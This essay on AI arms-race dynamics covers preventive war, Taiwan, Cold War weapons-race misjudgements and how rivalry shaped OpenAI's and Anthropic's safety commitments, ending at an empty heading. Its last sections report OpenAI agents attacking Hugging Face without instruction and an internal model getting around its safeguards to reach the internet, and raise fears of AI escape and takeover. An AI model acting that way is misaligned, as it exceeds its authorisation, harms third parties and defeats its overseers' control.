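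Mazarr is more optimistic because he doesn't expect a single moment when one country pulls decisively ahead. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he expects manufacturing to slow its effects, so neither side would face a sudden, complete defeat. He also reports that leaders were not yet considering preventive war when he wrote. Americans assumed that they were ahead and would stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

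This is plausible, but a war could still happen. Mazarr himself says that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. Leaders who expect a sudden loss of power could attack even if the change would really take twenty years. Slow progress also gives a worried government more time to prepare an attack, although it gives both sides more time to talk.

The attacker might be a country other than China or the United States. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage foreign AI projects, because China can try to catch up and Russia can't otherwise compete. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily remove that danger, because Russia might fear a joint lead by the United States and China as much as an American one.

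### Taiwan

Taiwan may be the most likely place for these fears to start a war between China and the United States. China already claims the island, and the United States supplies it with arms. The race that Rendall and colleagues fear would give both governments more reason to care who controls Taiwan's chip factories and whether they are running at all.

A Chinese government that feared American AI could try to slow it down without attacking American soil by blockading Taiwan, which could interrupt the supply of new chips. A blockade would also hurt buyers all over the world, including Chinese ones, but China would have less to lose if export controls already denied it the best chips. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was about to succeed. It would do much more to slow one that needed several more years of growth.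 A government planning a blockade for this reason would therefore have an incentive to act early, when the evidence about superintelligence was weakest.

A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI projects elsewhere. Delaney remarks that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting. The rule for attack shows why. Suppose that L is 100 and a is 0.5, and that in peacetime a strike on American data centres would do China 60 in harm, mainly because it would probably start a war. China would then need q to be above 1.2, which is impossible. If the war had already begun, the strike might add only 15 to the harm China suffered, and it would be worthwhile if q was above 0.3, even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

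It would be hard to tell, during such a war or afterwards, how much AI had to do with it. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and a blockade might be about that claim alone. But American officials who believed that a few months' delay could lose them the future might still respond to a blockade as an attack on their AI programme.

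## What earlier weapons races show about mistaken beliefs

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from producing a superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from earlier weapons races, in which governments also had to act on guesses about programmes they couldn't inspect. In four cases between 1938 and 1992, historians can tell what one side believed, what was true, and what the mistake led to.

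### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists who had fled from Hitler soon feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write that this fear was the main motive of most of the scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb.

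Germany was not building a bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons also needed the materials and workers.

The Allies didn't know this. The United States spent 0.4 per cent of its national output on its own bomb in 1944. The Allies also attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a rare form of water that the Germans wanted for a reactor. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes the campaign in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry taking heavy water to Germany. Fourteen Norwegian civilians died on the ferry, some twenty months after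 Hitler's decision.

The Alsos mission, a team of American officers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 it found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. He got it in April 1945, when the mission dismantled a small reactor it had found in a cave at Haigerloch and which had never sustained a chain reaction.

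This discovery had almost no effect on the American project, which suggests that a race can continue after the fear that started it is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had factories, a huge budget and a war with Japan to win, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

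Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. But they argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union couldn't have built its own so quickly without American secrets to steal. The delay might not have been very long, since physicists in every major country knew about fission.

### The American monopoly

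After 1945 the Americans misjudged how long they would stay ahead. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. The CIA was less confident, but as late as July 1949 it considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It had found uranium in Germany and eastern Europe, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given it details of the American design. The Americans discovered their mistake in September, when one of their aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific.

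Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for war continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace. Soon afterwards Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war, and the air force suspended Anderson.

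Its nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power than American leaders might have expected. In mid-1948 the country had only about fifty bombs, which crews still had to assemble before use, while the Soviet army was large enough to overrun much of western Europe. Stalin also knew that American leaders were unlikely to kill hundreds of thousands of people over a limited dispute. He had no bomb, but he cut off the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, and the United States responded with an airlift.

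Nuclear weapons have been poor tools for blackmail since then too. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state tried to force another to change something. States with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them.

Believers in first-mover dominance could reply that the United States might have dominated if it had been more ruthless. That is hard to rule out, although the country had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946. If they are right, the outcome also depends on what the winner wants, not only on what it has built.

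The American monopoly on the atomic bomb made the Soviet Union hurry. Stalin turned a small wartime project into a national priority within two weeks of Hiroshima. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many American experts came to believe that the Soviets had a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, and might use it to blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack. Official estimates of the Soviet force shrank as the evidence improved:

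| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500 in the early 1960s |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in September 1961 | About 4 |

Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, as writing that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet arsenal at exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. The declassified September estimate has the wider range shown in the table, but four is close to what historians now accept.

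The army and navy had argued for much lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers, but officials sidelined their dissent. The air force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues mention other cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

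Belfield and Ruhl blame the American sprint for bringing ICBMs into service sooner, and so for leaving presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it had known since 1961 that the gap was imaginary. It might have wanted a large force anyway, since the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs by the end of the decade, though some of those were probably a response to the American build-up.

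The Americans discovered their mistake mainly through satellite photographs. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. This reassured Americans, but Khrushchev also learned from it that his bluff had failed. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for his real weakness. Correcting a false belief in public can be dangerous if the truth frightens the other side.

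### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

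Many of these people seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote after emigrating to the United States that he had assumed this until December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. If so, the deception helped to justify Soviet weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

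It is less clear how much the belief influenced the leaders who ordered the expansion, because most of the relevant Kremlin papers are still secret. The generals wanted the weapons for their own reasons, and Soviet biologists gained money and modern laboratories. According to Alibek, his superiors still wanted a report of American cheating after he had seen the evidence against it. Some of them may have held on to the belief because it was useful to them.

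Western governments made the opposite mistake. They suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty but did not understand the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

By then the programme had already killed Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, although no army had used the weapon. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

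### Do arms races lead to war?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and the race against Germany took place mostly during a war that had other causes. Researchers who have studied larger samples of arms races disagree about whether they make war more likely.

In a 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, which turned a few wars into many. Paul Diehl used different rules in 1983 and found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that most wars did not follow one. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because countries that expect a war have good reason to arm.

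An article on the defence website War on the Rocks criticises the race metaphor. It cites three Cold War studies prompted by the worry that American policy relied too much on the idea that each superpower simply reacts to the other. The German and Soviet cases suggest that a weapons programme also has supporters at home who want it to continue whatever the rival does.

Charles Glaser, whose work Belfield and Ruhl use, asks whether a build-up suits the dangers a state faces, and calls it "suboptimal" if it doesn't. He accepts that racing can be sensible when attack is easier than defence, when a rival is rising, or when a new technology makes a leading country's existing weapons obsolete. Many people who expect superintelligence to be decisive believe these conditions hold for AI. The missile gap gives them a reason to check their facts about China, but not to change their minds about the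 technology.

Belfield and Ruhl chose the German bomb and the missile gap because they were false alarms, but governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet test of 1949 came years earlier than the CIA expected, and the Soviet biological programme was far larger than Western governments thought. A government that always discounted frightening reports would have missed both.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

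Some governments have gone further than racing and bombed the other side's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars. Israel carried out the two best-known peacetime raids before 2025.

In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and international inspectors were monitoring it, so experts still argue about how dangerous it was. After the raid, Iraq put much more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. In the Gulf War ten years later, American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites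 because the United States didn't know they existed.

In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy, but refused because he expected severe political consequences. In fact, few leaders condemned Israel. International inspectors later concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, so Israel seems to have been right about its target.

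In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had come close to being able to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's leaders first saw being close to a bomb as a deterrent, but as their other defences weakened in 2024, they came to see that displaying this ability might invite an attack. They quietly continued some weapons work and tried to calm relations with their neighbours, but did not rush to build a bomb. Iran's nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025 but did not protect it, and the country became less secure. After the attack, inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to its most highly enriched uranium.

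Iran was thus in the most dangerous position for a country with a nuclear programme, close enough to a bomb to frighten its enemies but without one to deter them. An AI project could put its government in a similar position if rivals thought the project was close to building a superintelligence but it had not yet produced anything that could defend the country.

#### When states decide to strike

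Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. "Serious consideration" included a leader authorising an attack that never happened, asking another country to help with one, or a cabinet member arguing for one in private. They then used statistics to see what made such cases more likely. Three things did:

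- The two countries had fought each other before.
- The country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two countries had very different foreign policy interests.

Neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for the effect of earlier fighting is nearly three times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the same data and code and got the same number. This shows that the calculation was correct, but not that the pattern would hold in other places or for other technologies.

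The finding about retaliation also conflicts with some historical cases. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because it feared the military consequences. India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it expected international condemnation. These concerns may affect individual decisions without showing up in the statistics, since states mostly consider attacking the programmes that frighten them most.

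The sample is also narrow. In Fuhrmann's historical survey, which ends before 2025, every attack after 1945 except the raid on Syria involved Iraq as attacker or target. Much of what we know about such attacks could therefore reflect a few unusual governments.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their results to Iran and thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, mainly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. That was a reasonable reading of their data, but in 2024 the two countries attacked each other's territory directly, and in 2025 Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities.

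The United States and China have two of the three risk factors, since they fought each other in the Korean War and their interests often conflict. The third factor is an undemocratic target, and every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack in Fuhrmann's survey was undemocratic. This suggests that China's programme is the more likely target, although people who worry about AI usually imagine China attacking the United States.

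#### Whether the attacks worked

Fuhrmann and Kreps studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. They found that the peacetime raids caused modest delays, while the wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed their targets or didn't know where the targets were. The successful attacks came well before the country was close to a bomb. Early attacks are also the hardest to justify, since the attacker has little evidence of an urgent threat.

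International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may drive a nuclear programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of safety. Prebeck's *Preventive Attack*, a study for the American military's Air University, concluded from earlier cases that the United States should not depend on such attacks. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* found no major increase in military action against nuclear programmes since 1945, though it did find early signs of one, especially in covert operations.

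Some feared weapons programmes succeeded without the expected disaster. President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would be more aggressive, and his government considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear facilities. China tested a bomb in 1964. Eight years later Richard Nixon visited Beijing, and the two countries began working together against the Soviet Union. An attack in 1963 would have prevented that cooperation, and Americans might still believe that the attack had saved them.

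#### Targets that already had the bomb

No state has successfully attacked a nuclear-armed rival's programme to stop the rival from becoming stronger, though some have considered it. Prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict in 1969. The closest thing to such an attack came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, and missed by a long way. This was hardly a preventive attack, because Israel had been able to build bombs for more than twenty years and Iraq was already fighting an American-led coalition.

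This record is somewhat reassuring about the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. For the same reason, Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about retaliation may not apply to them, since none of the targets in that study could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. But some people fear that superintelligence could make the other side's nuclear weapons useless. None of these rival programmes threatened to do that, so past leaders could let a rival build more bombs and still expect to deter it.

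### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran all these weapons programmes, so Hitler and Nixon could each end a project by deciding to. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, and they would still have customers, investors and domestic competitors to consider if the fear of China disappeared. They also publish much more than a weapons laboratory would. Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. This openness should make false alarms easier to correct, although a company may gain from exaggerating both its own progress and its foreign rivals'.

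AI capability is also harder to measure. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, points out that earlier arms races had simple measures, since anyone who could count the battleships, missiles or bombs would know who was ahead. The missile gap shows how hard that counting could be, but satellites could eventually photograph the launch sites. Satellites can photograph data centres too, and analysts can estimate how many chips each one holds, but these methods don't reveal how good the models inside are or whether a new algorithm has made the same chips ten times more useful.

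A government could also bluff more easily about AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that rivals might then spend heavily to match abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles worked for about four years. A false claim about AI could go undetected for longer if there was nothing to photograph, or be exposed sooner if the model was on sale and anyone could test it.

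The greatest difference from earlier weapons is that a superintelligence might escape its maker's control. A nuclear bomb can go off by accident, but it can't copy itself or resist being dismantled. The Sverdlovsk anthrax is a closer comparison, because it escaped from a secret plant and killed people the programme was supposed to protect. But the spores drifted with the wind and did not spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended within weeks. Nobody knows whether an escaped superintelligence could be contained, and earlier weapons races can't help answer that.

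## How fear of a rival shaped the AI companies

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they build advanced AI partly because someone worse might otherwise build it first. They may well mean it, but they also wanted to do exciting research, run important companies and make money, so they might have done the same thing without a rival to fear. Documents are good evidence of what the founders believed, but weaker evidence of whether this fear changed what they did.

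Some of the best documents come from a lawsuit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

Google bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London AI company, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email is the most direct evidence that fear of a rival helped create OpenAI, because Altman wrote it seven months before the launch and wasn't defending himself in public. But he was trying to interest Musk and may have picked an argument that Musk would like.

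The trial showed how long the fear lasted. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered it for The Verge, call Hassabis "a constant figure of fear" among OpenAI's leaders. According to AI Directory, Brockman recalled a dinner at which Musk asked, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Musk wrote in an email in 2016 that OpenAI was like the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play on a toy football field, while DeepMind was like the Super Bowl. In other messages, people worried that a nonprofit couldn't move fast enough to compete.

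The founders soon had similar fears about each other. In 2017 they discussed creating a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, warned him that a structure that allowed one person to control OpenAI might lead to the same "AGI dictatorship" they feared from competitors. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. Altman also said that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

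Musk told the court that he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with emails in which he had backed a for-profit structure and a takeover by his car company, Tesla. Both sides had a lot of money at stake, so the emails from 2015 to 2018 are better evidence than what anyone said about them in 2026.

Even the emails don't show how much of the motive was fear and how much was ambition. Someone who wants to run a powerful company can always argue that a worse person will run one otherwise. Fear of DeepMind was also a convenient reason to raise money, since a nonprofit that had to beat Google would need far more than donations could provide.

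Musk's later behaviour is hard to explain by the first-mover belief alone. He told Shivon Zilis, an associate who stayed close to OpenAI, that OpenAI had essentially no chance against DeepMind, particularly if he focused on AI at Tesla. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, but has testified that xAI probably won't be the first to reach AGI (Robertson, 2026). If he thought second place was worthless, he would have little reason to keep funding a company he didn't expect to come first.

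The fear that a single developer would dominate also helped create new AI companies. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Each new company could say it was making a monopoly less likely. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Musk that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead, ABC News reported. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he also called the "winner-take-all" struggle itself a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, but he had already been warning about AI for years. His testimony shows what an expert expects from a race, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's founders acted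 as they did.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court didn't have to decide whether the founders had been right to fear DeepMind.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's leaders knew that their company might make a race worse. In the company's 2018 charter, they worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

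Suppose DeepMind had convinced OpenAI in 2019 that DeepMind had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI by 2021. If OpenAI also trusted DeepMind's aims and attitude to safety, it should have offered to help. DeepMind could then have spent longer on safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. In the race models, this is like reducing the winner's advantage, because a developer willing to help the winner doesn't regard coming second as ruinous.

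The promise had serious weaknesses. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was trustworthy and how close it was, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI was also least likely to help a rival it distrusted, and its founders had started it largely because they distrusted DeepMind. The same charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI has kept that commitment and has never stepped aside.

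In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which according to Euronews (2026) drops the promise to step aside. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so it isn't clear whether the promise has formally ended. One possible explanation is competition. Another is that OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, had investors who would not want it to give its work to a competitor.

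Altman himself thinks the prize distorts people's judgement. In a blog post from the same month, quoted by Euronews, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That might make winning less attractive, but OpenAI can share its products with millions of people and still race to build the next model.

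### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic's founders started a company to build AI even though they thought AI was dangerous. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that how dangerous AI will be depends on how people build it, so a careful company can reduce the danger by developing safety methods and getting competitors to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". He also thinks that stopping AI development is impossible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

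Amodei gives recruitment as an example of the race to the top. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

Some evidence suggests that competitors copy Anthropic. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before it built more dangerous models. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies. They might have done so anyway, since governments were also starting to ask for safety plans. But Anthropic probably had some influence, given the timing.

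Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can pull the others towards better practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good work will make AI turn out well. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has improved its competitors' safety or how much it has sped them up, so outsiders can't check Amodei's claim that the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

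### Did the warnings advertise the prize?

If fear of a rival led people to found AI companies, those who warned about superintelligence may have helped to bring it closer. Altman has accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of this. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the earliest people to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

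Other evidence supports parts of this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015, three months before he suggested to Musk that somebody should beat Google.

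This shows that the founders heard the warnings, but not how much the warnings influenced them. Altman also had a reason to tease a prominent critic by giving him the credit. Yudkowsky never suggested founding a rival company, and he has blamed OpenAI's launch for destroying an early spirit of cooperation and making people care about who would build AGI instead of whether anyone could build it safely.

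Commercial incentives might have been enough to start a race without the warnings. Companies had business reasons to pursue AI that didn't depend on believing the first superintelligence would rule the world. Google paid $44 million in 2013 for a tiny company started by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, because their program was much better than others at recognising images. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, mainly to improve machine translation. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they were worried about their search business.

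But Google had its own chatbots before ChatGPT and was in no hurry to release them until OpenAI put it under pressure. Without the warnings, OpenAI might not have existed, and Google might have moved more slowly for a while. Large language models would probably still have appeared, since they were useful and several companies knew how to build them. So the warnings seem more likely to have changed the timing and which companies were involved than to have determined whether superintelligence is built.

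Musk, Altman and Amodei all warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They raced to build it anyway because each thought that stopping everyone was hopeless and that his own company would be more careful than its rivals. Convincing developers that superintelligence is dangerous may not slow them down unless they also think their rivals can be persuaded to stop.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

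Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and gave competition as one reason. The old policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it continued, and would have to pause if it couldn't provide them. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need protections against misuse and theft.

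Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes that promise. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

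Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which it lists in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
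| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have such models and one of the competitors is careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every developer is safe. Models of AI races also predict that developers will take the least care in close races like this one.

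A conditional promise may still have an advantage over an unconditional one. If Anthropic promised to pause whatever happened, a competitor that wanted to win would have no reason to slow down. Under the new policy, Anthropic will be more careful if its competitors can prove that they are careful too, which is the kind of assurance both sides need in a trust dilemma. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single secretive laboratory in China or California could be enough to cancel the promise.

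This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company put the reason in writing. But Anthropic (2026) also gives other reasons, most of which would have applied to a company with no competitors. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company.

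Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what it expected competitors to do. It also wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Critics disagreed about how bad the change was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, though the analysts' first reaction was "rather negative". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. According to Semafor, a board member said that the company preferred flexibility to binding itself in advance. But a pledge to pause is most useful when a company is strongly tempted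 to continue, and competition creates that temptation.

OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception. In April 2025 it wrote in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and would announce the change publicly.

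### Companies that slowed down

A few months later, some of the same companies did slow down. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that AI companies, unlike racing drivers, had no formal agreement to do this.

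Staff at leading AI companies also asked for a slower pace in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used a similar phrase as the title of his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A letter can't slow AI development by itself, but AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so they have more reason than most employers to listen to their staff.

In the essay, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted to do so because AI had begun to speed up the development of new models, and because he feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year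 or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called it a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down.

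Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Altman's quick promise suggests that at least some competitors will match a safety measure when another company goes first. It doesn't show that they would match one that delayed their models, since accepting evaluators need not do so.

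Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its ability to compete. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

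#### Anthropic's delay

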